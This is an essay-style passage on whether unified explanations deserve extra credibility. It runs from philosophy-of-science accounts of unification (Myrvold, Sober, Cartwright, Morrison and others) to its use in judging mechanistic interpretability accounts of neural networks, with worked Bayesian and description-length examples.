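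### Why a complete theory earns no bonus

On Myrvold's measure, a hypothesis rarely counts as unifying facts that it implies. Suppose h implies both A and B. Then Pr(A | h), Pr(B | h) and Pr(A and B | h) all equal 1, so I(A, B | h) = log [1 / (1 × 1)] = 0. Once we assume h, we already know B, so learning A can't tell us anything more about it. The unification term is then −I(A, B), which is zero if the facts were independent to begin with, negative if each already made the other more probable, and positive only in the unusual case where each made the other less probable.

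In the lamp example, "there is one switch and it is up" implies that every lamp is on. Each lamp directly supports this hypothesis by 1 bit, for a total of 5 bits, and the unification term is −3.09 bits. The net support of about 1.91 bits raises the hypothesis's probability from 1/4 to 16/17. "There is one switch" also ends at 16/17, because the lamps rule out the possibility that the switch is down. Only this second hypothesis, which leaves the switch's position open, has a positive unification term.

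This limit poses a problem for a common reading of Whewell, on which consilience means that a finished theory implies facts from distant fields. Myrvold replies that Whewell described induction in stages, in which scientists first choose a formula and only later determine its coefficients, such as λ in Newton's argument. The formula with an open parameter gets credit for unification when one kind of fact settles the parameter and so lets the formula predict the other kind. The limit also prevents a hypothesis from unifying independent facts merely by listing them. The hypothesis "A and B" covers both facts, but if they were independent, it unifies them to degree zero.

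A claim about a shared mechanism in a neural network can have an open parameter too. Suppose a model has 100 attention heads, and a researcher proposes that a single head copies every repeated name but doesn't know which one. Experiments with the names of people identify one head. The proposal then predicts that experiments with the names of places will identify the same head. If the model instead handled each kind of name separately, and every head were equally likely to do either job, the chance of a match would be 1/100. A match would therefore favour the single-head proposal by a factor of 100, or about 6.6 bits. The factor would be smaller if there were another reason to expect the same head, for instance if only a few heads could do the job. The match would not make the claim that "the model copies names" more probable, since that claim implies nothing about heads.

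### Whether a common origin adds anything

*On the Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of unification. Mutual information unification, which U measures, means making phenomena informative about each other. Common origin unification means tracing them to one cause or source. Myrvold argues that a common origin adds support only if it also makes the phenomena more informative about each other. Many people would disagree and say that the common cause itself makes the single switch the better hypothesis about the lamps.

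In his example, someone receives two lists of ten coin tosses, and the lists are identical. There are three hypotheses.

- H1: one fair coin produced both lists.
- H2: two fair coins produced one list each.
- H3: two fair coins produced one list each, and the results happened to match.

The evidence supports H1 and H3 equally, even though H3 has no common origin, and supports each 2^10 = 1,024 times as strongly as it supports H2. H3 remains a poor hypothesis because it started out 1,024 times less probable than H2, so the evidence only makes the two equally probable. On this analysis, we prefer H1 to H3 because a chance match was improbable from the start.

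Marc Lange criticized Myrvold's measure in 2004. According to *Unification and Surprise*, by Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, he argued that the measure makes confirmation too easy in some cases, since it would reward a theory that merely joins two unrelated theories. Under Myrvold's formula, a plain conjunction of two independent theories gains nothing, but one that also includes an unexplained correlation between their predictions can gain a great deal. Lange also compared Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in quanta with the hypothesis that it doesn't but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it did. Both make the same phenomena informative about one another. Lange thought Einstein's hypothesis should get more support from these phenomena because only it explains them.

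Jonah Schupbach replied in 2005 that such cases count against the measure only if one already assumes that unification must support a theory by explaining things. Myrvold agrees, and adds that however implausible Lange finds the coincidence hypothesis about light, its low probability before the evidence accounts for that. The coin example makes this reply convincing, because the boost that H3 gets stops looking absurd once one notices how improbable H3 was to begin with.

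Lange also had cases where Myrvold's measure makes confirmation too hard, and *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard 2018) develops one of them. A patient has a facial rash and pleuritis, an inflammation of the lining of the lungs. Lupus can cause both. Alternatively, flu may have caused the pleuritis and Bloom's syndrome, an unrelated disease, the rash. If a doctor assumes that the patient has lupus, seeing the rash gives no further information about whether there will be pleuritis. The same is true if the doctor assumes flu and Bloom's syndrome. Neither diagnosis therefore has an advantage on Myrvold's measure, although lupus clearly gives the more unified explanation.

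Blanchard argues that unification affects the prior probability here, the probability before the evidence. If each of the three diseases affects one person in a hundred, the prior probability of lupus is 1/100, but that of flu and Bloom's syndrome together is 1/10,000. If each disease also makes its symptoms equally likely, lupus is 100 times as probable as the pair. Blanchard says the lupus hypothesis has explanatory coherence, meaning its explanations of the separate symptoms make each other more probable. Since both explanations are "lupus", each guarantees the other. The coherence is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and for the two independent diseases it is 0.

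This advantage comes from the rules of probability, not a separate preference for unity, so it can disappear. If lupus affected one person in 10,000 and each of the other diseases one in 50, then one person in 2,500 would have both of the others, and the two-disease diagnosis would be four times as probable. Myrvold makes the same point with a similar example, in which he says a preference for common origins would mislead doctors.

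Blanchard also concedes that explanatory coherence doesn't distinguish a law from a coincidence. "Gases obey Boyle's law" and "gases behave by sheer luck as if they obeyed Boyle's law" each provide a common account of how two gases behave. The coincidence even scores higher on coherence because it has a lower prior, and its prior is lower for a reason unrelated to unification.

Myrvold doubts that any general rule about priors would favour common origins. He offers only the maxim "Place little prior credence in things you take to be improbable", and admits that it is empty. How probable a common origin is before the evidence depends on what one already believes about the subject. For example, Ptolemy believed that if the earth turned, clouds and thrown objects would never appear to move east, because the ground would always move east faster than they did. He could therefore reasonably think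 a sun-centred system very improbable, however well it unified the planets.

Scientists often seem to treat a common origin as strong evidence. Michel Janssen argued in 2002 that tracing striking coincidences to a common origin is a pattern of inference that recurs across the history of science, and Copernicus was one of his cases. But in Copernicus's case the common origin also makes the facts informative about each other, so we can't tell from it which of the two properties makes the hypothesis more probable. The same is true of Jean Perrin's argument for atoms, which Myrvold discusses. Perrin listed 13 different phenomena that, if atoms exist, can all be used to measure the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, so any one of the measurements predicts the other twelve.

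Lipton gave a more modest defence of explanation. He suggested that people are often bad at judging probabilities and do better by asking which hypothesis explains more. Myrvold accepts this as a rule of thumb, but he would correct the rule if it disagreed with the probabilities.

### Finding a unified theory when nobody expected one

Castellani and colleagues think Myrvold's view of evidence is too narrow because it considers only the facts that a theory predicts. They think the discovery that a unified theory exists at all can also be evidence. They point out that Whewell emphasised surprise: before Newton, nobody had seen a connection between Kepler's three laws.

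Their argument applies under three conditions.

1. Scientists have data from two or more distinct domains.
2. The data are so different and complex that the scientists do not expect any unified theory to cover them all.
3. They find one anyway.

The scientists can then infer that the viable theory, the one that agrees with all the data anyone could collect in the domain, is probably unified. That would explain why the data allow a unified theory. If they search for other unified theories and find none, they can also infer that the one they have is probably the viable one. This second inference is weaker if the discovery shows them how to construct many more unified theories.

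The first inference has a simple formula. Let u be the prior probability that the viable theory is unified. Let s be the probability that some unified theory would fit the available data even if the viable theory were not unified. After scientists find a unified theory, the probability that the viable theory is unified is

u / (u + (1 − u) × s).

If s is 1, a unified theory was bound to exist, so finding one leaves the probability at u. The smaller s is, the more surprising the discovery is and the more it raises the probability.

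A toy example has one unified theory and nine others, and the unified theory is twice as likely to be viable as any one of the others. The probability that the unified theory is viable, u, is therefore 2/11, or about 0.18. Without any surprise, it stays at that value. If s is 1/10, the formula gives 0.69. Castellani and colleagues then allow for a possible second unified theory, which lowers the figure to 0.66.

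They also apply the formula to grand unified theories in particle physics, which treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as parts of a single force. Only about 3.2% of the possible sets of particles would fit such a theory, and the known particles do fit. If the prior probability of grand unification was 0.03, that fit raises it to 0.49.

This is still ordinary Bayesian updating. Castellani and colleagues define the hypothesis as "the theory that these scientists developed", whatever it turns out to be, so they can learn that it is unified and update on that. Myrvold instead defines a theory by its content, so whether it is unified is not something to discover. Castellani and colleagues acknowledge that a high enough prior for unified theories could produce the same final probability without any surprise. They also note that the argument would work for any property of a theory that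 was both unexpected and a plausible feature of the world. So the argument does not show that unification is special, and its strength depends on how well someone can estimate s.

Conspiracy theories show why s matters. They trace many events to a common origin, and their supporters are often amazed that everything fits. Castellani and colleagues argue that, on Janssen's account, a well-made conspiracy theory would have to get considerable credit for this unification. On their own account it deserves almost none, because the methods for building conspiracy theories are so flexible that someone could construct one whether or not the events were related, which makes s close to 1. Supporters are amazed because they underestimate how easy it is to construct such a theory.

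Serious research can have the same problem. Some scholars linked the spread of the Indo-European languages to the spread of farming from Anatolia, and others to horse riding on the Eurasian steppe. Each proposal explained two large developments together. Recent genetic studies of people and horses have cast doubt on both and may point to a more complicated history. Castellani and colleagues suggest that researchers should have been wary from the start, because the data were so loose that a careful scholar could find some unified story in them.

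For a neural network, s would be the probability that researchers could find a compact account that fits the tests even if the network were a patchwork. This probability could be high, given that the tiny "exclusive or" network had 45,543 perfectly fitting explanations. But those explanations were not especially compact, and s would be low if the researchers' method rarely produced compact accounts of patchworks. Researchers could estimate s by applying their method to networks deliberately built as patchworks.

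### Hypotheses with unrelated parts

Myrvold's measure concerns the facts that a hypothesis covers, while Votsis (2015), in *Unification*, asks whether evidence for one part of a hypothesis supports the other parts. Votsis calls a hypothesis monstrous to the extent that its parts lack this connection. One example joins the claims that 8497 isn't prime, that the moon's far side isn't flat, and that Elizabeth I's coronation took place on a Sunday. All three are true, but evidence for one doesn't support the others.

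On Votsis's account of unification, two parts of a hypothesis are connected if the truth of one changes the probability of the other, or if together they imply some basic fact about the world that neither implies alone. Votsis measures unification by considering every way of dividing the hypothesis into parts and calculating the proportion of pairs that are connected. Repeating the same content does not raise the score, since unifying means bringing different things together.

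A list of black ravens scores high for unity. Any two items on the list together imply that there are at least two black ravens, which neither implies alone. A list consisting of a raven on earth, a decaying particle on Jupiter and an exploding star scores low. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism scores high because visible light, radio waves and other radiation all satisfy the same equations. The score depends on content rather than wording, so "ravens 1 to 100 are black" scores the same as a list of a hundred separate statements. Likewise, a network's stored pairs of names can't gain unity just by fitting into one template. Their unity depends on whether evidence that the network stores one pair makes it more probable that it stores the next.

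The probabilities in Votsis's measure are objective: they depend on frequencies or tendencies in the world, not on anyone's opinion. This makes the measure hard to use, because even a short hypothesis has a great many pairs of parts and we know few of the probabilities. Votsis accepts this but argues that we can still compare clear cases.

The condition about joint implications also raises a problem like the one Kitcher faced with projectable terms. Someone could invent the category "raving", which covers black ravens and exploding stars, and point out that a black raven and an exploding star together imply that there are at least two ravings. Votsis can reply that this doesn't count because it isn't a basic fact about the world, but that reply requires knowing which categories are basic.

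The condition about probabilities is easier to apply to a network. Researchers can test a hypothesis on one kind of input and check how often the outcome correctly predicts what happens with another kind. If heads that copy people's names nearly always copy place names too, the two claims support each other. If they copy place names no more often than randomly chosen heads do, the hypothesis that joins the two claims is monstrous in Votsis's sense, even if both are true of the network in question.

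## The view that unity counts as evidence only in some subjects

Myrvold's theorem works with whatever probabilities people put into it, so it cannot determine which ones they should start with. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that only knowledge of a particular subject can. On this view, no general rule favours unified hypotheses. A biologist and a physicist may both have good reason to prefer a hypothesis that assumes less, but their reasons may be unrelated, and either could turn out to be wrong.

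Philosophers call the preference for fewer assumptions parsimony, or Ockham's razor. In *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, Sober points out that under Bayes's theorem parsimony can matter in only two ways. The more parsimonious hypothesis may have been more probable before the evidence, or it may make the evidence more probable, which statisticians call having a higher likelihood. According to a review by Velasco, Sober had already argued in a 1988 book that the value of parsimony depends on the context. The 1990 essay went further and suggested that scientists might stop using the razor altogether.

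### When shared wings indicate shared ancestry

Sparrows and pigeons have wings, and iguanas do not. Suppose the common ancestor of all three had no wings. If sparrows and pigeons are each other's closest relatives, wings could have appeared once, in an ancestor of both birds. If sparrows are closer to iguanas than to pigeons, wings must have appeared at least twice. Many biologists prefer the first family tree because it requires fewer changes. It is also the more unified explanation, since it traces both birds' wings to one origin.

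Sober asks why needing fewer changes should count in a tree's favour. A tree alone does not make any pattern of wings probable or improbable, because the probability also depends on how often wings appear and disappear. If the chance of a change is 1/10 on every branch, in either direction, the probability of the observed pattern is as follows.

- On the first tree it is 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.081. The iguana's branch stays wingless, and either the birds' common ancestor gains wings that both birds keep, or each bird gains wings separately.
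- On the second tree it is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.009. The pigeon gains wings on its own branch. Then either the sparrow does the same, or the ancestor of sparrows and iguanas gains wings and the iguana loses them.

The evidence favours the first tree by a factor of nine. But if the chance of a change is 1/2 on every branch, both trees give the pattern a probability of 1/8, and the wings don't favour either tree. Sober adds that the wings can favour the second tree if rates of change differ between branches in the right way. *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity* notes that biologists often have data for which the most parsimonious tree is not the one with the highest likelihood.

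Under the parsimony method, some similarities are also not evidence of a close relationship. Snakes and crocodiles both lack wings while robins have them, but the common ancestor of all three had no wings either, so any family tree needs only one change, the gain of wings in the robin's line. Biologists need to know what the ancestor was like to tell which similarities matter.

Parsimony can also affect the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is considered. When wolves attack, musk oxen form a ring with the adult males on the outside. Some biologists thought this behaviour had evolved for the good of the herd, because herds that formed rings outlasted those that didn't. In 1966, the biologist George C. Williams proposed instead that each animal does what is best for itself. A large ox does better to face a wolf and a small one to run, which produces the ring. He preferred this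 explanation because it was more parsimonious.

Sober thinks the argument was reasonable but had little to do with parsimony. A trait that harms individuals but helps their group can evolve only if groups differ enough from one another, and if they multiply and die out fast enough to outpace selection within each group. Williams believed that few populations meet these conditions. If he was right, a trait picked at random is unlikely to have evolved for the good of the group. This low starting probability stops mattering once biologists find a population that meets the conditions, as some have argued many insect populations do. Similarly, a general view about how often networks share mechanisms is useful for a network nobody has examined, but direct evidence about a particular network should override it.

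In his later book *Ockham's Razors*, Sober still held that arguments from parsimony always depend on assumptions about the case at hand, though they need not assume that the world is simple. In *The Perils of Parsimony*, Roche (2018) rejects even the modest claim that a more parsimonious theory is more probable, other things being equal.

Myrvold's theorem is general, but it does not conflict with Sober's view. The five lamps favoured a single switch by a factor of 16 only because, under the rival hypothesis, a separate coin toss decided each lamp. If one person had turned on every switch in the room, the lamps would all have been on however the electrician had wired them, and so would not have favoured a single switch.

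### Two springs and one line

Forster and Sober's 1994 argument for unified models, that extra adjustable parameters fit the errors in the data, applies in many sciences at once. It rests on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which gives each model a score:

score = log-likelihood of the best fit − number of adjustable parameters.

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability (or, for continuous measurements, the probability density) that the model gives the data with its best-fitting parameter values. The score estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source.

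The penalty corrects for this fitting of errors. In the standard case, an unneeded parameter raises the log-likelihood of the old data by 1/2 on average, because it adapts to their errors. New data have different errors, so the same parameter lowers the log-likelihood of an equally large new set by 1/2 on average. The log-likelihood of the old data therefore overstates that of the new data by an average of 1 for each parameter.

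Suppose a student hangs various weights from two springs and measures how far each spring stretches, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 mm. At every weight, the true stretch of one spring is 0.4 mm more than that of the other. A straight line has two adjustable parameters, its slope and its starting height, so a shared line for both springs has two parameters and two separate lines have four. On average, the results are as follows.

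| Measurements per spring | Shared line: log-likelihood | Shared line: score | Separate lines: log-likelihood | Separate lines: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −27.8 | −29.8 | −26.4 | −30.4 |
| 100 | −286.8 | −288.8 | −281.8 | −285.8 |

The separate lines always fit the old data better. With ten measurements per spring, they fit better by 1.4, which is less than the extra penalty of 2, so the shared line scores higher. With a hundred, they fit better by 5 and score higher. They would also score higher with ten measurements per spring if the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 mm instead of 1 mm.

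The shared line is false in both rows because the springs differ. With ten measurements it still predicts better, because the student cannot estimate such a small difference accurately enough for the estimate to help. Forster and Sober's argument therefore supports the claim that unified models predict accurately, not that they are true, and the support is strongest when data are noisy and scarce.

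Researchers who study a trained network have neither problem in the usual sense. The network's calculation is normally fixed, so the same prompt gives the same activations apart from small rounding differences, and a researcher can easily test thousands of prompts. But nobody can test every prompt, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens.

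Unity can still help prediction when the sample is small. Suppose a researcher measures how much an attention head raises the probability of a repeated name in 20 prompts, half with people's names and half with place names. The effect varies from prompt to prompt for reasons that the description "this head copies names" leaves out. If the researcher chose the prompts at random, this variation acts like measurement error. One average for all names may then predict new prompts better than two separate averages, even if the head treats the two kinds of name slightly differently. This advantage disappears as the researcher adds prompts, and it doesn't extend to prompts unlike those in the sample. Better prediction also doesn't show that a single mechanism produces the effect.

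### Unified theories that may not explain

Margaret Morrison doubted that unifying and explaining go together. Her book *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000) examines five cases from physics and biology, including Maxwell's electromagnetism and Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Falkenburg and Hartmann's summary in *Models, Unification, and Simulations* (2021), each theory unified its phenomena in a different way, largely through a particular mathematical structure. Morrison concluded that no single account of unification covers all five cases, and that the features that unify phenomena are often not the ones that explain them.

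In the early 1860s, Maxwell described electricity, magnetism and light as processes in one mechanical medium, the aether. He later presented the theory without relying on any specific mechanism, because he thought the evidence could not settle which mechanical model of the aether was correct. The later equations still covered all three, but in Morrison's view they unified the phenomena without explaining them, since they no longer described how the effects came about.

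Morrison also distinguished reductive unification, which shows that two classes of phenomena are of one kind, from synthetic unification, which only describes them within one theoretical framework. Maxwell's equations relate the electric field to the magnetic field but keep them as separate quantities, so they unified the two fields only synthetically. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 made this unification reductive, because whether an observer finds an electric or a magnetic field depends on how the observer is moving.

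Muller, in *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories* (2001), replies that Morrison uses "explanation" to mean a mechanical account, whereas Friedman used it to mean reducing the number of independent facts. If so, Maxwell's theory explained in Friedman's sense even though it lacked a mechanism. Morrison also pointed out that physicists accepted the theory only after Hertz's experiments of 1887 confirmed that electromagnetic waves exist. Muller answers that nobody thinks unification is enough for acceptance. He argues that it works as a tie-breaker when two theories do equally well in other respects and only one of them unifies earlier theories. Maxwell's theory had no such rival, so the case doesn't count against this role.

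Muller's reply defends unification as a reason for choosing a theory, but it doesn't undermine Morrison's distinction between synthetic and reductive unification. "The model copies what came earlier" is a synthetic unification of Llama-2-7b's behaviour, because it puts nonsense strings and translation under one description. It is not a reductive unification, because the same heads do not handle both.

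### Patchwork laws and tinkered organs

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright holds that nature itself may lack unity. Her book *The Dappled World* (1999) opens by claiming that the laws describing the world are "a patchwork, not a pyramid" (quoted in *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright*, 2014). Different laws may hold in different regions, there may be no rule for combining them where they overlap, and some events may fall under no law.

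In *Introduction*, a summary of the book, Cartwright argues from how scientists test laws. They work hard to design experiments that exclude any influence they can't model. A successful experiment therefore supports only the claim that the law holds as long as nothing interferes that the theory can't describe. Reliable regularities usually come from what Cartwright calls a nomological machine, a fixed arrangement of parts protected from interference, such as a battery or the planetary system. Physicists have no good model of the forces on a banknote fluttering down in a windy square, so in her view they have no evidence that Newton's laws determine its path.

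Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* defends universal laws. Physicists can solve the basic equation of quantum mechanics exactly for hydrogen, and the solution gives energy levels that match the light hydrogen emits, without ad hoc assumptions. The equation is too hard to solve exactly for larger atoms, so physicists use a mixture of approximations. Hoefer attributes this mixture to the limits of human calculation, so the same equation could still govern every atom.

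Lipton grants that there could be universal laws that nobody will ever know, even though physicists have failed to model many real situations, but he says the history of failures points towards a dappled world. Cartwright is warier of arguing from history, which contains some striking extensions of theories to new domains and many failed ones. She would judge each proposed extension on its own evidence, which is close to Sober's position. In response to arguments like Hoefer's, she says she could think of many reasons why science is patchy if she had independent assurance that universal laws exist. Without it, she thinks it wiser to bet that the world is as it appears.

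Researchers do have that assurance for a neural network. The same weights and arithmetic apply to every prompt, so Hoefer's side is right by construction at the lowest level. But this doesn't settle whether the network has a shared mechanism at a higher level, because the arithmetic is just as universal in a network that copies every name with one head as in a network that uses a different head for each kind of name.

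In his 1977 article *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob gave a different reason to expect patchworks. He compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes something useful out of whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer, who works from a plan and chooses suitable materials. Lungs, for example, developed from part of the gut of early fish. The result depends on what was available at the time, so two organs that do the same job may have different histories and structures. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately, although they look much alike, with a lens in front and a retina behind. It would therefore be wrong to infer a common origin from the resemblance. Their structures also differ, since the light-sensitive cells face the light in the octopus and away from it in humans.

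A unificationist's best reply is that tinkerers reuse parts. Jacob himself stressed that very different animals are made of much the same kinds of molecules, and that evolution often makes something new by rearranging them. So a history of tinkering is a reason to expect many shared components, even where there is no shared plan. The reuse of parts and the lack of a shared plan are both claims about how evolution works, and they apply to another process only if it builds things in a similar way.

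### People who explain too broadly

Scientists often feel strongly that a unified explanation must be right. Whether to trust that feeling depends on whether people also have it when the pattern is wrong. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder ran two experiments on this question in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013). They started from Friedman's and Kitcher's idea that explaining something means fitting it into a broad pattern. They reasoned that if people try to do this when they explain, asking them to explain should make them worse at learning a pattern with exceptions.

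In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, called Dax and Kez. Each description contained a colour that no other vehicle had, a clue about climate (such as "drives on glaciers" or "made in Africa") and three irrelevant details. After each guess, the participants learned the right answer and had seven seconds to study the vehicle. Half had to explain aloud why it might belong to that type, and the other half had to say whatever they were thinking. They repeated the set of ten until they got every vehicle right or had done 15 rounds.

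For some participants, every Dax suited cold places and every Kez suited hot ones. For the others, the experimenters swapped the climate clues of two of the ten vehicles in each round, so those two broke the pattern. The colours always gave the right answer, so these participants could still get a perfect score by memorising them.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In later tests, the explainers were better at classifying vehicles by climate clue and worse at classifying by colour. Explaining had therefore drawn them towards the pattern and away from the individual cases, rather than just changing how attentive they were overall.

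The second experiment asked 164 people to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Each individual had a unique name and picture. Age and personality also predicted the answer, either perfectly or with two exceptions each. This time the comparison group expected to explain the answers later, so both groups had reason to think an explanation existed. Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns were reliable but led to more errors when they had exceptions. The explainers made significantly more errors than the comparison group on the exceptions themselves, even in the fifth and last round, after seeing the correct answers four times.

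The psychologists designed these tasks to bring out the harm, and they note that ignoring exceptions can help when data are noisy. The participants were students and other members of a university community who had seconds to study each case, whereas interpretability researchers can spend months on one circuit and design new tests. Still, expertise may not remove the tendency, as Peters and colleagues draw on findings from across the cognitive sciences to argue that scientists also overgeneralise by default. If people tend to find a broad pattern convincing whether or not it has exceptions, their conviction is poor evidence that it has none.

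### One factor of 16 and three starting points

Suppose the tests on a network favour a shared mechanism over a patchwork by a factor of 16, as the lamps favoured a single switch. If p is the probability of a shared mechanism before the tests, and a patchwork is the only alternative, the probability afterwards is

16p / (16p + 1 − p).

Someone who starts at a probability of 0.5 ends at about 0.94, someone who starts at 0.1 ends at 0.64, and someone who starts at 0.01 ends at only 0.14. All three have seen the same evidence and reasoned correctly, but the third should still consider a patchwork much more likely.

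More evidence can make up for a low starting probability. To get from 0.01 to 0.94, a researcher needs a factor of about 1,600 instead of 16. In the lamp example, twelve lamps would be enough, because each additional lamp doubles the factor. But the factor doubles only if the lamps would be independent without a common switch. A thousand prompts that differ in one word may add little evidence, since a mechanism that handles only a narrow range of cases could produce the same result on all of them.

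Inferring a unified mechanism inside a network from a unified account of it therefore requires the shared-structure assumption, that one mechanism handles all the cases the account groups together. Researchers can give this assumption a probability and test it by intervention, as Feucht and colleagues did for copying. But anyone who says that a unified account is probably true because it is unified has already given the assumption a substantial probability, and has to defend that probability for the kind of network and behaviour in question. The defence depends largely on what training favours.

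## The case for preferring unifying explanations of networks

If we prefer unifying explanations of networks because they are more likely to be true, we need a way to tell how unified an explanation is and a reason to expect trained networks to fit such explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a set of criteria called the Explanatory Virtues Framework. An explanation qualifies only if it concerns the model itself, refers to real parts of it, traces causes step by step and makes testable predictions. The framework then ranks the qualifying explanations by virtues drawn from Bayesian reasoning, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing theories, the physicist David Deutsch's views on good explanations, and Hempel's emphasis on laws.

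Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a 2018 book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a detailed defence of the claim that these virtues indicate truth. Their own contribution is to define the virtues precisely enough that researchers could calculate them.

### A formula that gives finished circuits no credit

Let E be an explanation and x₁, ..., xₙ the observations it covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define

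co-explanation = log [Pr(x₁, ..., xₙ | E) / (Pr(x₁ | E) × ... × Pr(xₙ | E))].

Co-explanation is high if E makes the observations much more probable together than one would expect from their separate probabilities. Unification is the average co-explanation over all the observations someone might have made. Co-explanation is Myrvold's I given the hypothesis, without the subtraction that turns it into U, so the five lamps again score 4 bits with one switch and zero bits with five switches.

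The formula has the same limitation as Myrvold's measure. If researchers finish analyzing a circuit and can predict every output with certainty, the circuit scores zero whether one head copies every name or a thousand heads copy one name each.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider what they call the straightforward explanation, a record of every calculation the network performs on a given input. They say it fails to unify because it treats each input independently. Its score under the formula is zero, but so is the score of a perfect account of a shared mechanism.

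The formula is more useful for a proposal that leaves some detail unspecified. One example is the proposal that a single unidentified head does all the copying, where the observations are the results of interventions. Suppose a model has 128 attention heads, and separate experiments on people's names, place names and product codes all identify head 40. If every head was equally likely before the experiments, the single-head proposal has a co-explanation of log₂(128²), or 14 bits, because any one result determines the other two. Under the proposal that each kind of text has its own head, chosen independently, co-explanation would be zero.

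The score drops to zero once the researcher writes down "head 40 copies all three", so the formula can measure how much a proposal gains from a match between experiments, but not how good the finished circuit is.

### Why circuit research gets a low mark

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods (clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and compact proofs) by how much weight each gives to the explanatory virtues. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and represents each group by a typical member. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy.

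Ayonrinde and Jaburi give clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis the lowest of three marks for unification. All three methods also get the lowest mark for appealing to general laws, while compact proofs get the middle one. The unification mark for sparse autoencoders may seem harsh, since a single dictionary has to represent every activation in a layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit sparse autoencoders with some co-explanation for this reason.

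Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that researchers usually study circuits one task at a time. The standard criteria require a circuit to reproduce the behaviour, include everything that matters for it and contain nothing superfluous. Two circuits of 20 components each, for different tasks, could meet these criteria whether they shared 18 components or none. Researchers do not usually treat shared components as a reason to prefer a pair of explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like explanations built from units that recur across tasks within one model, and cite induction heads as an example.

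Some researchers compare listing a model's features with naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. They add that sciences that search for general laws have tended to progress faster. If so, interpretability researchers have a practical reason to look for unity, but the historical record doesn't make any particular unified account of a network more probable.

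Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that general laws of training are starting to emerge. They call the prospective theory "learning mechanics" and expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology. Part of their evidence is that similar representations appear in different models. But the theory would mainly describe coarse statistics of learning, such as how a model's performance depends on its size. Such laws could hold even for networks whose individual behaviours come from a patchwork of mechanisms.

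Although Ayonrinde and Jaburi urge researchers to seek unification, they do not count it among the most important virtues. They reserve that status for simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation gives a high probability to data that nobody had when they devised it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log Pr(data | E) − complexity of E.

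Deutsch's example is the seasons. One could replace the gods in the Greek myth about winter and still predict one winter a year, but changing the tilt of the earth's axis in the scientific explanation would change its predictions.

Unification can still affect the ranking through the complexity term, because an account that states an operation once is shorter than one that repeats it for every task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe unification as a drive to compress explanations when there are many phenomena to explain.

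### Counting an explanation in bits

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state it, plus the number needed to state what it leaves unexplained. If complexity is in bits and logarithms are base 2, the expression for being hard to vary is the negative of the description length. An explanation is then hard to vary if no small edit would shorten the total description.

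In the model with 128 heads, naming a head takes 7 bits, since 2⁷ = 128. Suppose stating what a copying head does takes 40 bits. Three accounts of how the model copies people's names, place names and product codes then have these lengths.

| Account | Bits to name heads | Bits to state operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head, one operation | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Three heads, same operation | 21 | 40 | 61 |
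| Three heads, three operations of equal length | 21 | 120 | 141 |

Most of the saving comes from stating a single operation. An account can make that saving even if the network has no shared mechanism, as the second row shows. Only the last 14 bits depend on one head performing the operation in every case.

Two errors can be enough to outweigh those 14 bits. Suppose each account predicts, for 1,000 prompts, whether removing a certain head will stop the copying. Identifying one wrong prediction takes about 10 bits, because it could be any of the 1,000, and identifying two takes about 19. If the three-head account makes no errors, its total is 61 bits. The one-head account totals 57 bits with one error and 66 with two, so it is shorter overall only if it makes fewer than two. (These totals leave out the bits needed to state the number of errors, which can be made equal for every account.)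 By this measure, a shared explanation is better only when sharing saves more bits than it takes to correct the additional errors. Description length also distinguishes a finished circuit from a record of every calculation, which the co-explanation formula cannot do.

The 14-bit saving equals the proposal's gain in co-explanation when three experiments identified head 40, and for the same reason. Under the usual rule for converting lengths into prior probabilities, each extra bit halves the probability, so a particular head doing all three jobs is 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as probable as a particular assignment of three heads. But there are 16,384 times as many ways to assign three heads independently as to choose one. Counting bits this way therefore assumes even odds between "one head, whichever it is" and "a separately chosen head for each kind of text". Sober would ask what justifies even odds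 for this kind of network.

The figure of 40 bits also depends on the language of the explanation. A language with a short word for copying gives the induction head a short description, but a different language could give one to some stranger operation instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this by defining description length relative to a background theory, and they regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question. Kitcher faced a similar difficulty with the predicate "would cast a shadow if lit, or if coated, or if unrolled", since a language with a single word for it would turn his several patterns into one.

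### Methods that search for short descriptions

Training usually rewards a sparse autoencoder for using few dictionary entries at a time, which can lead to very large dictionaries. In an extreme case, the dictionary could have an entry for each activation the autoencoder has encountered, so every description would be a single entry. The description would still be long in bits. Picking one entry from a dictionary of about a million takes 20 bits, the same as picking two from a dictionary of about a thousand, and the larger dictionary takes far more bits to write out.

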